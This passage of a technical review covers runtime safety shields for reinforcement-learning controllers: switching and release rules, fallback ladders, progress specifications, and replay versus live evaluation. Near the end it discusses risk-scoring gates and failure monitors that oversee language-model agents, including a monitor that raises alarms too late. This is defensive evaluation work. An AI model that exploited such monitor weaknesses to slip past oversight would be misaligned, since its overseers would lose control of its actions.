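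With a latching shield, even this controller could end up suppressed, probably because the spacecraft drifts the wrong way while the controller is still identifying what has happened. The shield treats the drift as a failure and puts the spacecraft into a safe hold, and the latch prevents the recovery that was about to follow. Shojaei's remedy is a recovery deadline, which allows for the controller's adaptation by giving it a limited time to recover before the shield steps in. The controller stayed 94.5% autonomous, and the shield still caught cases in which it failed to recover. If that percentage measures time, the fallback was in control for the other 5.5%.

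How long should the deadline be? Shojaei sets it by split conformal calibration, which turns a sample of past cases into a threshold with a known error rate. The appendix of *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) sets out the general recipe. Collect *n* calibration cases that played no part in training, give each a score, and choose an acceptable error rate α. The threshold is the score in position

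⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

when the scores are in ascending order, where the brackets mean rounding up. A new case then has a score at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α.

For a deadline, the natural score is the time the controller took to recover. With 99 recoveries and α = 0.05, the position in the sorted list is 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th shortest recovery took 40 seconds, the deadline is 40 seconds, and the next recovery has at least a 95% chance of meeting it. The method works whatever the shape of the distribution, but at this α it needs at least 19 recoveries, because with fewer the position falls beyond the end of the list.

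The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to have come in any order. A new kind of fault breaks this assumption. When faults went beyond the range used in training, Shojaei's controller recovered from only 57–67% of them even after retraining, so a deadline calibrated on faults within that range would carry no guarantee for faults outside it. Successive moments of one flight aren't exchangeable either, because each depends on the one before, so each calibration case should normally be a whole recovery.

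The guarantee is also an average. If one type of fault makes up 5% of cases, the 95% figure could hold even if the controller missed the deadline every time that fault occurred. The deadline also depends on how failed recoveries are counted. If they count as infinitely long, a large sample of the strength faults would give no finite 95% deadline, because the controller never recovers from 5.6% of them. Leaving them out gives a finite deadline, but the guarantee then covers only faults from which the controller can recover.

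Most importantly, this calibration limits false alarms but doesn't limit harm. A 95% deadline means the shield will cut short at most about one in 20 genuine recoveries, but waiting 40 seconds may still be unsafe. A spacecraft in open space may be able to wait that long, but a linen robot rolling towards a trolley can't. The shield therefore also needs a hard safety limit that trips it at once, even if the deadline hasn't passed.

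Conformal calibration can instead be used to limit how often a shield misses danger. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, a robot's policy proposes a short series of actions and a learned model predicts the chance that they will spill a bottle. The shield accepts the series only if the highest predicted chance stays below a threshold set by the calibration. Whether the error rate refers to missed spills or to needless interventions depends on which cases the designer collects.

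### Choosing among several fallbacks

A shield can also shorten interventions by recovering faster. The delivery robot of Jäger and colleagues has several fallback controllers, and it returns to its learned controller once it is well inside a verified region around its path. Each fallback has its own set of states from which it can recover safely. Together they cover more states than any one of them, so the learned controller can go further before the shield has to act. During a recovery, the decision module can also switch fallbacks if that would speed up the recovery.

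The second improvement is to fit the recoverable region to the robot's current conditions. The equations for the robot's error include the curvature of the path, so a region that has to hold on every bend is smaller than necessary on a straight stretch, and a shield that uses it will intervene too early there. Jäger and colleagues therefore have the robot assemble its region as it drives, from pieces that they verified before deployment.

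The experimenters tested the design in a simulation of the equations used in the proofs, then in a more realistic simulator with effects that the equations leave out, and then on a physical robot. They used the realistic simulator to find out how far ahead the shield has to predict, because a simulation of the equations alone can get that setting wrong. The learned controller was trained by behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to copy recorded driving. The robot stayed safe when the experimenters injected faults, and the shield also worked with the cloned controller.

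Jäger and colleagues considered a gradual handover and decided against it. In a blending design, the command is

*u* = (1 − σ) *u*<sub>policy</sub> + σ *u*<sub>fallback</sub>,

where σ rises from 0 to 1 as the system approaches danger. This avoids abrupt switches, but the two commands can cancel out. If the linen robot's policy commands one unit forward and the fallback one unit back, the robot stops where σ = 0.5, although either controller alone would have moved it. The blend has created a standstill of the same sort as the undesired equilibria of safety filters.

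### Searching for the rule that uses the policy most

Researchers usually fix a switching condition and then measure how much time the policy gets. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, instead search for the switching rule that gives the policy the most time, with safety as a hard requirement. At each step, the rule selects either the policy or the fallback, and earns a reward for selecting the policy. They then change the rewards to account for unsafe states and use a standard learning algorithm to search for the best rule. They prove that if the best rule under the changed rewards has a non-negative total reward, it is safe and also optimal under the original rewards. This result applies to the true optimum, which a learning algorithm may only approximate.

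One common rule lets the policy continue as long as a simulation of it shows no collision within some period. This can be unsafe because the simulation may reveal a collision too late to avoid it. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. A simulation that looks one second ahead first detects a wall when it is 10 metres away, but the car needs 12.5 metres to stop.

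Switching to the fallback before it loses the ability to recover is safe, but it can interrupt a policy that would have stayed safe on its own. For example, a policy may steer a car safely round an obstacle while passing too close to it to brake in time. The recoverable-set rule would brake before the car got that close, but a rule that could predict the policy exactly would let it carry on.

In this setting, Miller and colleagues prove that the best safe rule depends only on the current state and needs no memory. Hysteresis and hold times are forms of memory, so they can't increase the policy's share in such a model, because it has no penalty for switching. If every switch carried a penalty, as in the machine that had to restart after each handover, the best rule would depend on which controller was already running, and a hysteresis band could be useful.

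A rule that maximises the policy's share may also not finish the task. Miller and colleagues note that if the rule must guarantee arrival at a target, there may be no best rule. For example, if the policy circles near the target and the fallback drives straight to it, each extra lap by the policy earns more reward. Any rule that eventually gets the agent to the target can then be improved slightly by letting the policy circle longer first.

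The tests involved following another vehicle and avoiding obstacles in up to three dimensions, and some used aircraft models. In most scenarios, the learned rule used the untrusted controller significantly more than the rules based on simulation or reachable states did.

*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) reduces needless fallback by delaying the switch to the recovery controller. Its framework calculates the latest time at which that switch is still certain to succeed, and switches shortly before then. Until the switch, the new controller's commands go through unchanged, so its performance is unaffected. Only the recovery controller needs an accurate model. Delaying the switch doesn't determine when the new controller should resume control.

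### Noise at a decision boundary

Even without a shield, a policy can get stuck at a boundary between regions where it chooses different actions. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) demonstrates this with two small simulations. In one, a point moves round a circle and has to reach the circle's rightmost position. PPO learned to take the shorter route, clockwise from the top half and anticlockwise from the bottom half. The two routes are equally long from the leftmost position. With measurement noise of size 0.1, a point that started there received contradictory commands and was still close to its start after four seconds.

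In the other simulation, a vehicle moves forward at constant speed and has to steer round an obstacle. A second algorithm, Deep Q-Network (DQN), which uses a neural network for Q-learning, learned to pass the obstacle on the left from one side of the centre line and on the right from the other. With the same noise, a vehicle that started on the line kept changing direction and crashed because it couldn't stop. Even very small noise can cause this.

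The remedy is to train two policies that cover overlapping regions. De Priester and colleagues first find the critical points, where nearby starting states lead in opposite directions, and divide the states there. They extend each half across the boundary by running the motion backwards in time from there, for half a second in the circle example. They then continue training a separate copy of the policy on each extended region. A memory variable records which copy is active and changes only when the measured state leaves that copy's region.

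On the circle, the clockwise policy covers angles from 0 to 1.13π and the anticlockwise policy covers 0.87π to 2π. In the overlap, which is about 0.82 radians wide, the point keeps moving in its current direction. With the same noise as before, it reached the target from all five starting angles, with either policy active at the start. The vehicle also passed the obstacle from all five of its starting positions.

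The paper requires the overlap to be wider than the size of the noise. If errors can go in either direction, the bound that Wong and colleagues proved for two-threshold rules requires it to be more than twice that size. The circle easily meets this stricter condition. The vehicle's noise is 0.1, so its overlap would have to be wider than 0.2, but the plotted runs show only that it is at least 0.11 wide.

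This test shows that memory can prevent not only brake wear but also a standstill, when the standstill comes from switching between two moves that would each have worked. It does not test a policy and its fallback, because both policies here work towards the goal.

### What a band costs when conditions change suddenly

The drawback of the memory is that the system keeps acting on an old decision. If a push moves the point on the circle to just under 1.13π while the clockwise policy is active, the point continues clockwise, although that route is 30% longer than the counterclockwise one.

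With a shield, the harm from a band depends on whether danger falls or rises. Suppose the workload of the machine that trips at 80 degrees drops right after a trip, so that the policy would now be harmless. A rule with no band returns control after one step of cooling from 80.9 degrees. With release below 76, the machine idles for six steps, five of them needlessly. When danger suddenly rises, the band does no extra harm, as long as the designer made it by lowering the release threshold and left the trip threshold unchanged.

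A recovery deadline has the opposite weakness. It avoids needless fallback when the controller is about to recover, but if the controller has failed, the spacecraft's shield doesn't act until the deadline passes. To choose between the two, a designer has to know whether returning control late does more damage than triggering the shield late.

### How the rules compare

No common test covers all these rules. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that evaluations of shields and backups report false alarms, safety margins, task success and recovery success together, because a system that often stops unnecessarily hasn't solved the problem. The entries below are based mainly on how each rule works, and they list the systems on which researchers tried it.

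| Rule | Missed danger | Needless fallback | Switches | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latching | No risk from returning control | Everything after the danger has passed | One trip per reset | Simulated spacecraft (Shojaei) |
| Lookahead or distance check, with retraining (Phan and colleagues) | Possible if the model is wrong | Lasts until the check succeeds, which may need a better policy | No immediate second trip | Simulated rover, pancreas and pendulum |
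| Recovery deadline (Shojaei) | Harm can occur during the wait | Limited by the chosen error rate | Fewer trips during recovery | Simulated spacecraft |
| Several fallbacks with an inner release region (Jäger and colleagues) | Possible if the model is wrong | Shorter, because the shield can pick a faster recovery | Limited by the gap between the regions | Simulations and a physical robot |
| Learned switching rule (Miller and colleagues) | Possible if the search misses the optimum | As little as the search can find | No limit, because switches are free | Simulated vehicles and aircraft |
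| Overlapping regions (de Priester and colleagues) | Possible if noise exceeds the design limit | None, but some routes are longer | Noise alone can't cause repeated switching if the overlap is wide enough | Two small simulations |

Latching is still the best choice in this list for a fault that the controller can't correct. For a passing hazard, the checks by Phan and colleagues and by Jäger and colleagues seem better, because they require evidence that the system can stay safe before control returns to the policy. The deadline suits a narrower case, in which the controller is known to recover and the system can tolerate the wait.

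Only the design of Jäger and colleagues was tested on hardware as well as in simulation, on one type of robot following a path. The F-16's ground collision system has a much longer record in real use, but it protects a human pilot, who can choose a different course after the recovery.

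## Tests of shims and fallbacks that keep the task moving

Returning control at the right moment doesn't help if the policy then repeats the blocked move. The linen robot in front of the parked trolley needs a way round it, which a designer can add without retraining the policy. The shield can remove only the dangerous part of a command, choose a substitute that suits the task, or try a series of fallbacks in turn. The designer can also make progress a requirement in the specification.

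### Removing only the dangerous part of a command

In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) tested graded correction on a simulated drone flying between waypoints in a forest. The policy is a neural network that turns camera images into velocity commands. The shield filters these commands 100 times a second and stores the surfaces the depth camera detected in the last 15 seconds, so it can account for trunks beside and behind the drone.

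The filter predicts where the drone will be in 0.4 seconds at its current velocity. For each of the 24 recorded points nearest to that position, it computes *h*, the distance to the point minus a safety radius of 0.55 metres. The drone may approach the point at no more than

1.5*h* metres per second,

with a stricter limit when *h* is above about 2.7 metres. If the command is too fast, the filter subtracts the excess and keeps the sideways part. At a predicted distance of 1.55 metres, the drone may approach at 1.5 metres per second, and at 0.75 metres it may approach at 0.3. Inside the safety radius *h* is negative, so the drone has to move away.

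Before this filter runs, a height rule makes the drone climb if it is below 0.8 metres. After it, a speed cap limits horizontal motion to 0.7 metres per second in any direction the camera can't see, unless the drone is retracing its own path.

If a trunk is straight ahead, the command has no sideways part to keep, and the drone can stop, as the robot did at the top of the disc. Lee therefore added two manoeuvres. When the nearest recorded point is less than 0.45 metres away, the shield takes over and retraces the drone's path for up to a metre. It then nudges the drone, turning it towards the waypoint and moving it forward at up to 0.6 metres per second for one second. The shield also nudges the drone if it has progressed less than 0.3 metres in five seconds.

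Lee flew six versions of the policy on the same 180 missions, with and without the shield. For the version that did best without the shield, adding it raised the success rate from 21.1% to 52.2% and cut crashes from 72.2% to 22.2%, but raised timeouts from 2.8% to 23.3%. That is 90 fewer crashes, 56 more successes and 37 more timeouts.

The drones that ran out of time had typically reached 71% of their waypoints, after about three stalls and four nudges each, while successful flights averaged less than one stall. The nudges kept the unsuccessful drones moving rather than hovering, but the shield interrupted them so often that they couldn't finish.

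The shield flew the drone on its own commands for about 6.8 seconds per mission, a fallback share of roughly 8%. But the distance filter altered commands for 12.9 seconds and the speed cap applied for 13.6, so the fallback share understates how much a graded shield intervenes.

The drone also crashed during the manoeuvres. In a pilot of 36 missions with the final shield, 7 of the 9 crashes happened while the shield was flying the drone on its own commands. With an earlier version, 10 of 11 did, and most of those collisions were with trunks beside or behind the camera. That version retraced the path at 0.5 metres per second without passing the retreat through the distance filter. Lee applied the filter to the retreat, slowed the retreat to 0.3 metres per second and made several other changes, and successes in the pilot rose from 12 to 20.

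These figures don't prove that the manoeuvres cause crashes, because the shield takes over when a drone is already in trouble. A retreat begins 0.45 metres from a recorded point, and the simulator counts a crash at 0.35 metres from a trunk. At 0.69 metres per second, the median speed at the pilot crashes, the drone covers 0.17 metres in the 0.24 seconds before it starts to respond, so some retreats probably began too late to work.

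Lee revised the shield after flying 36 of the 180 test missions, but success was almost the same, at 52.1%, on the other 144. The results come from static simulated forests and speeds of little more than one metre per second.

### A policy that copies the override

One of the policy's inputs is the last command sent to the drone. When Lee's shield alters a command, it also writes the altered version back into that input.

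This matters because the policies tended to copy their last command. In the expert flights used for training, each command usually differs from the previous one by only about 0.02 metres per second, so a network can imitate the expert closely by repeating itself. Lee tested for copying by swapping single inputs between recorded moments. For a policy trained only by imitation, swapping the last command changed the output by 0.85 metres per second, while swapping the camera image changed it by 0.01. This policy failed all 60 missions. The main policy had further training on states that earlier policies had reached on their own, but it still mostly copied its last command on the expert recordings.

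Copying could turn a brief stop into lock-in. If the shield commands zero velocity and writes that back, a policy that copies perfectly will keep commanding zero after the danger has passed. The nudge gives it a forward command to copy instead. Copying could also help, because once the filter has redirected a command past a trunk, the policy's next command already points that way.

The write-back doesn't seem necessary for the improvement, although Lee suspected that it contributed. Two of the six policies choose their actions without the last command as a direct input, and their success rates rose by 32.8 and 31.7 points, compared with between 30.0 and 34.4 points for the other four.

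The comparison is confounded, though. One of the two policies copies the drone's measured speed, which the shield also changes, and the last command still indirectly influences both policies through a network that predicts the next observation. Lee has not tested the shield with the write-back switched off, so the write-back's effect is unknown. The risk of a permanent standstill is also uncertain. When Lee set the last command to zero in expert recordings, the main policy still commanded 1.42 metres per second, but those recordings came from drones already flying.

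### Choosing the substitute by simulation

A policy on a grid has no sideways part of a command to keep, so the shield has to pick a whole new action. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, choose it by simulating what the agent could do with the shield in place. Dyna-Q is a version of Q-learning that practises on a model of the environment as well as on real steps. Once the agent is trained, each step runs as follows:

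1. The shield checks whether the trained policy would stay safe for the next *N* steps. If so, the agent acts as usual.
2. If not, the shield copies the estimates for all states within *N* + 1 steps into a temporary table.
3. It draws *K* random pairs of a nearby state and an action. For each pair, it replaces the action if it is unsafe, looks up the result in the model, and updates the temporary estimate for the action it drew.
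4. The agent picks an action from the temporary table, usually the one with the highest estimate.
5. The shield checks this action as well, replaces it if necessary, and executes the result.

In the earlier trolley example, the linen robot needed 23 overrides before its estimate for "forward" fell below its estimate for "sidestep". Here those 23 updates can all happen in simulation before the robot moves. The draws are random, so with 20 nearby states and five actions in each, it would take about 2,300 draws to update "forward" at that spot 23 times.

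Jin and colleagues argue that the temporary estimates converge to the best ones for the shielded agent under three main conditions: the model is complete, *N* is large enough to cover every reachable state, and the surroundings don't change. A nurse walking through the corridor breaks the last condition, because the simulation checks safety against the current constraints and can't predict how they will change.

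A short horizon could also produce a loop. Suppose the trolley blocks a side corridor and the way round starts ten steps back, but *N* is 3. Near the trolley, the simulation may favour backing away, because the estimates it uses for what happens after the third step still come from training, when the corridor was clear. Once the robot has backed up a few steps, the trained policy passes the three-step check again and the robot returns to the trolley. The algorithm never changes the trained estimates, so the robot could repeat this indefinitely.

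In Jin and colleagues' grid-world tests, even short horizons could be enough to find the best path, and the agent handled changes in the environment without further training. Grids are a favourable case because a model can include every state and action.

### A ladder of fallbacks

If no proposal is safe, better ranking won't help. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, prescribe a sequence of fallbacks for this case. Normally, their system generates 8 or 16 short sequences of actions. A learned model scores each one for progress and for the risks of collision, failure and getting stuck, and a shield built from the robot's geometry and physical limits removes the ones that break its rules. The robot starts on the best sequence that remains. If none remains, the system works down a ladder:

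1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
2. Recover, by reversing to the most recent state in which at least one proposal passed.
3. Replan, with more proposals, more randomness and a shorter horizon.
4. Ask a person to take over, and save the observations for later analysis.

The robot tries the safest move first and the most demanding last. Braking is always available, so if a completed stop counted as success, the robot would never try the next move. The test for moving on has to concern the task, for example whether the shield accepts any new proposal from the policy. Reversing may return the robot to a state from which the policy drives straight back to the trolley. A designer could count these returns and have the robot replan after the second.

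A bigger gap is that lock-in may not trigger the ladder at all. Standing still in front of a trolley is usually safe, so if "stay here" is among the proposals, it passes the shield and the list is never empty. The learned score for getting stuck may not help either, since Zhong and colleagues define being stuck as making no progress while commanding motion, which excludes a robot that commands itself to stand still.

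In 600 simulated episodes of robot-arm tasks, the full system succeeded 7 percentage points more often than one with only the shield (*p* ≈ 0.014). Its 3-point lead over a system that only ranked proposals could be due to chance. Neither comparison isolates the ladder's effect. Zhong and colleagues recommend reporting how often a robot reaches each step of the ladder.

### Switching after 40 steps without progress

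Dimša, Grouev and colleagues (2026), in *PA-SaR*, used lack of progress as the trigger. Their simulated rescue robot searches a 20-by-20 grid for six stationary victims while fires spread. It can see three cells away, has 500 steps to find all the victims, and may slip one cell off course on dangerous terrain.

A policy trained with PPO proposes each move. The shield rejects a move if the destination, or a neighbouring cell that the robot might slip into, contains a victim or fire or looks too dangerous. A planner then chooses a replacement. It considers short sequences of moves, discards any in which a slip could put the robot into a fire or a victim, and picks the one that should reveal the most. If it finds no such sequence, the robot waits.

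This fallback explores, unlike one that only brakes. Even so, the shielded robot found every victim in 30% of 250 runs, against 43% for the policy without a shield. Dimša and colleagues then added a completion fallback, in which the planner takes over for the rest of the run after 40 steps in a row without seeing a new cell. Success rose to 40% with this addition.

| Controller | Found every victim | Cells seen | Collisions per run | Harm events per run | Planner's share of commands |
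|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 43% | 69% | 117.7 | 175.8 | 0% |
| Policy with shield | 30% | 64% | 0 | 12.0 | about 37% |
| Shield and completion fallback | 40% | 64% | 0 | 12.1 | about 65% |
| Cautious planner alone | 36% | 57% | 0 | 11.9 | 100% |
| Planner that ignores slips | 94% | 79% | 0.2 | 6.5 | 100% |

(Collisions are with walls and victims. Harm events also include a random charge for time spent on dangerous terrain. The cautious planner is the one that the shield uses.)

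With the completion fallback, the planner issued most of the commands. The switch latches, so the policy never regains control, even if it could have finished the search from the position the planner reached. Dimša and colleagues did not test limits other than 40 steps, or a version that returns control to the policy.

Treating the runs as independent gives an uncertainty range of about 2 to 18 points for the 10-point gain. A paired test would be better because both versions ran on the same maps. The paper's paired tests found no significant difference in success between the robot with the completion fallback and either the policy alone (*p* = 0.42) or the cautious planner alone (*p* = 0.18).

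The average share of victims found rose only from 71% to 72%. Each additional successful run requires finding at least one more of the six victims, so a 10-point rise in success should raise that average by at least 1.7 points if nothing else changes. The completion fallback therefore probably helped mostly in runs that were missing only one or two victims, and may have done slightly worse than the policy in some others.

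A less cautious planner might help more than a different trigger. In a separate test on 500 larger maps, the cautious planner completed 34.4% of runs without a collision. A version that guards against slips only where its estimates suggest one could happen completed 81.2%. In one run, this version waited next to a victim until repeated scans had made its estimates certain enough for it to pass through a narrow gap. Waiting helped because each scan changed the planner's estimates, whereas the linen robot gets no new information by standing in front of the trolley. Dimša and colleagues did not try this planner as the shield's fallback.

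On the 20-by-20 maps, the planner that ignores slips was the best of the five at finding victims and avoiding harm. It took 274 milliseconds per decision, compared with 53 for the shield with the completion fallback. The wide, safe corridors probably helped the planner, but if a robot could take that long over each decision, there was little reason to use the learned policy on these maps.

### Putting progress into the specification

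All these designs add progress to a shield whose specification covers only safety, which allows endless waiting. Other shields include progress in the specification, so an algorithm can work out in advance when and how to enforce it.

Dynamic omega-regular shielding is one approach. An omega-regular property is a condition on endless runs that a finite automaton can express, such as "the robot visits the ward again and again". An algorithm can find the states from which the robot can guarantee these visits, whatever the modelled environment does, and rank each state by the number of steps the robot needs to reach the ward in the worst case. From every state in this set, some action is certain to lower the rank. The shield forbids actions that leave the set and makes rank-lowering actions more likely. A dynamic shield can change how strongly it favours rank-lowering actions as the system runs,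 so it can mostly leave the policy alone while the task is going well.

In the two-cell grid, if a shield makes the agent go up from A one time in ten, the agent makes nine wasted round trips on average. If the shield instead starts at 10% and adds ten percentage points at each later visit to A, the average falls to about 2.7, and the agent is certain to leave by the tenth visit. The change makes little difference to an agent that would have left by itself on its second visit.

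The guarantee depends on assumptions about the environment. If the model allows someone to block the corridor forever, the shield can't guarantee arrival from any state, so the designer has to assume that blockages end.

Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), is a restricted form of temporal logic for writing such conditional guarantees. Its formulas combine ordinary safety rules with a requirement that if certain conditions hold again and again in the environment, the system will achieve certain goals again and again. For the linen robot, the condition could be "the corridor is clear" and the goal "the robot is at the ward".

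If the corridor stays blocked, the robot satisfies this formula by doing nothing, because the formula requires deliveries only while the assumption holds. A badly written specification might even let the robot satisfy the formula by parking in the corridor and blocking it.

A shield's specification can be repaired when its assumptions fail. A monitor compares the assumptions with what happens. When one is wrong, an algorithm searches for a weaker assumption that fits the record, then checks whether the robot can still guarantee its goals. If it can't, the algorithm weakens a goal as little as possible, perhaps from "reach the ward" to "reach the ward or return to the laundry", and computes a new shield. The robot's safety rules stay in force throughout.

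A monitor can detect a broken assumption only if the assumption has a time limit, such as "every obstacle leaves within five minutes". The limit then determines how long the robot waits before the repair begins.

Loop avoidance treats lack of progress as a safety violation. Designers can write the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next", "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, and an ordinary shield can enforce it. For example, a rule might forbid the agent from taking the same action in the same position twice within 20 steps. In the two-cell grid, the agent could go right from A once, but on its return it would have to choose "up".

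The combined rules must be realizable, meaning that some strategy can obey them all forever, whatever the environment does within the assumptions made about it. Otherwise the robot could drive into a dead end where every safe move repeats an old one. An algorithm that checks realizability in advance can rule out such dead ends. For a robot with continuous sensors, the check must cover every combination of readings that the designer considers possible.

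The memory needs a limit too. A world with 100 positions and five actions has only 500 position-action pairs, so no robot can go more than 500 steps without repeating one. The designer can clear the record at each delivery or forbid only recent repeats, though the second option still allows loops longer than the period remembered.

### The order of shim and shield

A shim that acts after the shield can undo its work, because the motors receive a different command from the one the shield approved. The safety proof doesn't cover the shim, however small it is. Even slowing down can be unsafe. In Lee's design, the speed cap comes after the distance filter, and nothing checks its result. Suppose the drone is inside the safety radius and the filter requires it to retreat at 0.3 metres per second. It is also moving sideways at 1.2 metres per second, in a direction the camera can't see. The cap scales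 the whole command down to 0.7 metres per second, so the drone retreats at only 0.17.

Jin and colleagues check the action against the shield again in the last step of their algorithm, and their safety proof depends entirely on that check. Even if the simulation before it were wrong or random, the agent would still take only actions that the shield accepts. The design of Zhong and colleagues is similar, because its learned scores can reorder the permitted proposals but can't add a forbidden one.

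The final check has to apply to fallbacks as well as to the policy. In the rescue robot, the shield rejects moves onto terrain above a danger threshold, but the planner that chooses the replacement moves treats terrain danger only as a cost. The planner may therefore send the robot into a cell that the shield would have denied to the policy. Dimša and colleagues list this as one reason why harm events remained.

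A second check with the same model misses the same hazards as the first, such as a trunk that the camera has never seen. Two corrections can also conflict. If Lee's distance filter ran again after the cap, it would restore the retreat to 0.3 metres per second but raise the total speed to 0.74, slightly above the cap. It would be better to apply both limits in a single calculation, since a command with a sideways speed of 0.63 meets both.

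The final check can also bring back the lock-in that the shim was meant to prevent. If the linen robot's shim proposes a sidestep and the shield rejects it, the robot brakes again. Braking is right if the sidestep is dangerous. If the shield is too cautious, a shim placed before the shield can try other moves, but it can't get the robot past the trolley until the designer changes the shield.

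## Replaying logs compared with running the shielded agent live

A designer who has changed a shield, or put a shim in front of it, can usually test it on plenty of recorded runs. In a replay test, the designer feeds the recorded states to the shield in order and counts how often it would have intervened. This takes little effort and nothing can crash. But each next state in a recording resulted from the action the agent took at the time. If the shield would have braked a robot, the recording still shows the robot driving on, so the designer can't see what braking would have led to.

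### A two-mode example

Take an invented agent that is always in one of two modes. At each step under the policy, there is a 5% chance that the shield trips and the fallback takes over. At each step under the fallback, there is a 2% chance that the policy regains control. Over a long run, the agent must enter the fallback as often as it leaves it. If *s* is the fallback share, this means

(1 − *s*) × 0.05 = *s* × 0.02,

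so *s* = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.02), or about 71%.

Suppose the designer has only logs of the policy running without a shield, and the shield would have tripped on 5% of the recorded steps. The replay then gives 5% whatever the release chance is. The live share would be 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50), or about 9%, if the release chance were 50% instead of 2%, and it would approach 100% if the fallback never released control. The logs contain the trip rate but not the release rate, which depends on what happens while the fallback is in control.

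Replay can also overestimate how often the fallback is in control. In the temperature example, the temperature in an unshielded log climbs towards 90 degrees and stays there, so a replay would put the fallback in control almost all the time. When the shielded agent runs live and the shield releases control below 76 degrees, the fallback is in control 75% of the time.

A replay program can track a hysteresis shim's mode and wait for the recorded signal to reach the release threshold. This looks more realistic but has the same flaw. Suppose the log comes from an unshielded linen robot that scraped past a parked trolley. The recorded gap widens again a second later, so the replay releases the brakes. In a live run, the gap would not have widened, because the robot would still be standing a metre short of the trolley.

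Short live trials can also understate how much time an agent spends in fallback. If the two-mode agent with the 2% release chance starts under the policy, it is expected to spend only 32% of the first 20 steps in fallback, and 61% of the first 100.

### What replay tests well

The shield changes nothing in a run until it first trips. If the policy and surroundings are the same as when the log was recorded, a shielded agent would go through the same states up to that point. Replay can therefore be used to work out whether and when the first trip happens, for any trip threshold. In the two-mode example, this gives the correct average of 20 steps before the first trip. The rest of the run is best ignored, because the override could have led the agent to different states.

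Replay is also a good way to compare two versions of a shield, because the designer can run both over the same log and inspect the states where their decisions differ. A log recorded without a shield can reveal false alarms, because it shows what the policy did when nothing stopped it. If the shield would have tripped but the robot passed without incident, the trip may have been needless. It may still have been justified if the robot had a near miss, since a robot that clears a trolley by a centimetre was probably lucky. For recorded crashes, the designer can check how early the shield would have tripped and whether that left enough room to brake.

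*Towards Safe World Models* includes latency among the things an evaluation should report, and notes that response time should be judged relative to the physical hazard. Replay can measure computation time, but not how long the brakes take to act. For computation time, *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) reports 0.42 milliseconds per step for evaluating its learned barrier function on a robot-arm task. Replay is useful for fixing software faults, such as a timer that doesn't reset between runs or a crash when a sensor reading is missing, because the engineer can feed in the same inputs until the fault is fixed.

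A shield can fail even if each of its parts does well when tested alone. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) tested guardrails for a language model that steers a simulated vehicle between obstacles. One fallback reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way, close to the 85.2% achieved by a controller that could read the simulation's exact state. They then paired this fallback with a monitor trained to recognise whether the next action would cause a failure. The pair did little better than the unguarded agent, because the monitor often raised the alarm too late for the fallback to recover.

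### Why reweighting the log doesn't help

Off-policy evaluation uses records of one policy to estimate how another would perform. A common method is importance weighting, which Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*. It weights each recorded action by the same kind of ratio as PPO, the new policy's probability of taking the action divided by the logging policy's. To evaluate a whole run, the designer multiplies the weights of all its steps, so a run that the new policy would produce twice as often as the logging policy counts double. The estimate is right on average if the logging policy had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take.

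A shield breaks this condition. Where it trips, the shielded agent always brakes instead of taking the policy's action. If the logged policy never braked in those states, every logged run that reaches one gets a weight of zero, and no run records the braking that would have happened instead. The estimate then depends entirely on runs in which the shield would not have tripped.

In the two-mode example, only 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%, of 100-step runs have no trip, and their fallback share is zero. Importance weighting therefore estimates the fallback share at 0%, which is further from the true 61% than plain replay's 5%. The weights should average about 1 but here average 0.006, which is a sign that the estimate is unreliable.

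If the logged policy had braked at random 1% of the time, each braking step would have a weight of 100. Three braking steps in a row after a trip would have a one-in-a-million chance of occurring and a weight of about a million. No realistic log would be large enough for fallback spells that last 50 steps on average.

Other methods fit a model of the rewards or of future returns and use it to estimate what the log doesn't cover. For braking in front of a trolley, that estimate is a guess. Doubly robust estimators combine a model with importance weights and are reliable if either is accurate, but if the log contains no fallback actions, both can be wrong.

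Singh and colleagues tried two of these methods on a simulated lunar lander. The true returns of six policies ranged from −211 to 139. Importance sampling estimated all six at between 53 and 68, and fitted Q-evaluation estimated them at between 9,226 and 9,247. Singh and colleagues emphasise that both methods ranked the policies correctly, which is true within each of two groups of three. Across the groups, importance sampling gave the best policy a lower estimate than a policy whose true return was −9. Rankings might be enough to choose between two similar policies, but a designer can't get the fallback share from them.

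### Replay and live runs of an AI agent's safety gate

No published study appears to have tested the same reinforcement learning shield or hysteresis shim both by replay and live. The closest comparison is *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which studied language-model agents that carry out tasks by proposing computer commands. A second model scores the risk of each command, and a gate runs or blocks the command based on that score. An agent causes harm when it executes a command that breaks the rules of its test environment.

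The replay follows each logged run to the first step where the new gate would act differently from the old one. If there is no such step, the recorded outcome still applies. If the new gate would end the run at that step, any earlier harm still counts, and the designer has to assign a value to the stopped run. If the agent would continue after the block, the log doesn't contain enough information to determine the outcome.

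A replay of 1,000 logged runs predicted a harm rate of 0.039 for a gate that stops the run, and the rate in 1,000 live runs was 0.030. The difference could easily be due to chance, and it is within the margin of 0.03 that Zhao and colleagues set beforehand. But that margin is as large as the live rate, so I would not put much weight on this result alone. A test with an airline-booking agent is more convincing. The harm rate was 0.512 without a gate, and replay predicted that the gate would reduce it by 0.049. In 1,200 live runs, the reduction was 0.050.

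Replay works here because nothing happens after the intervention. The equivalent shield would switch the robot off and wait for a porter. Even then, the result depends on stopped runs being harmless. The gate stopped 372 of the 1,000 logged runs before any harm. If a stopped run later led to harm with probability *p*, the predicted rate would be

0.039 + 0.372*p*,

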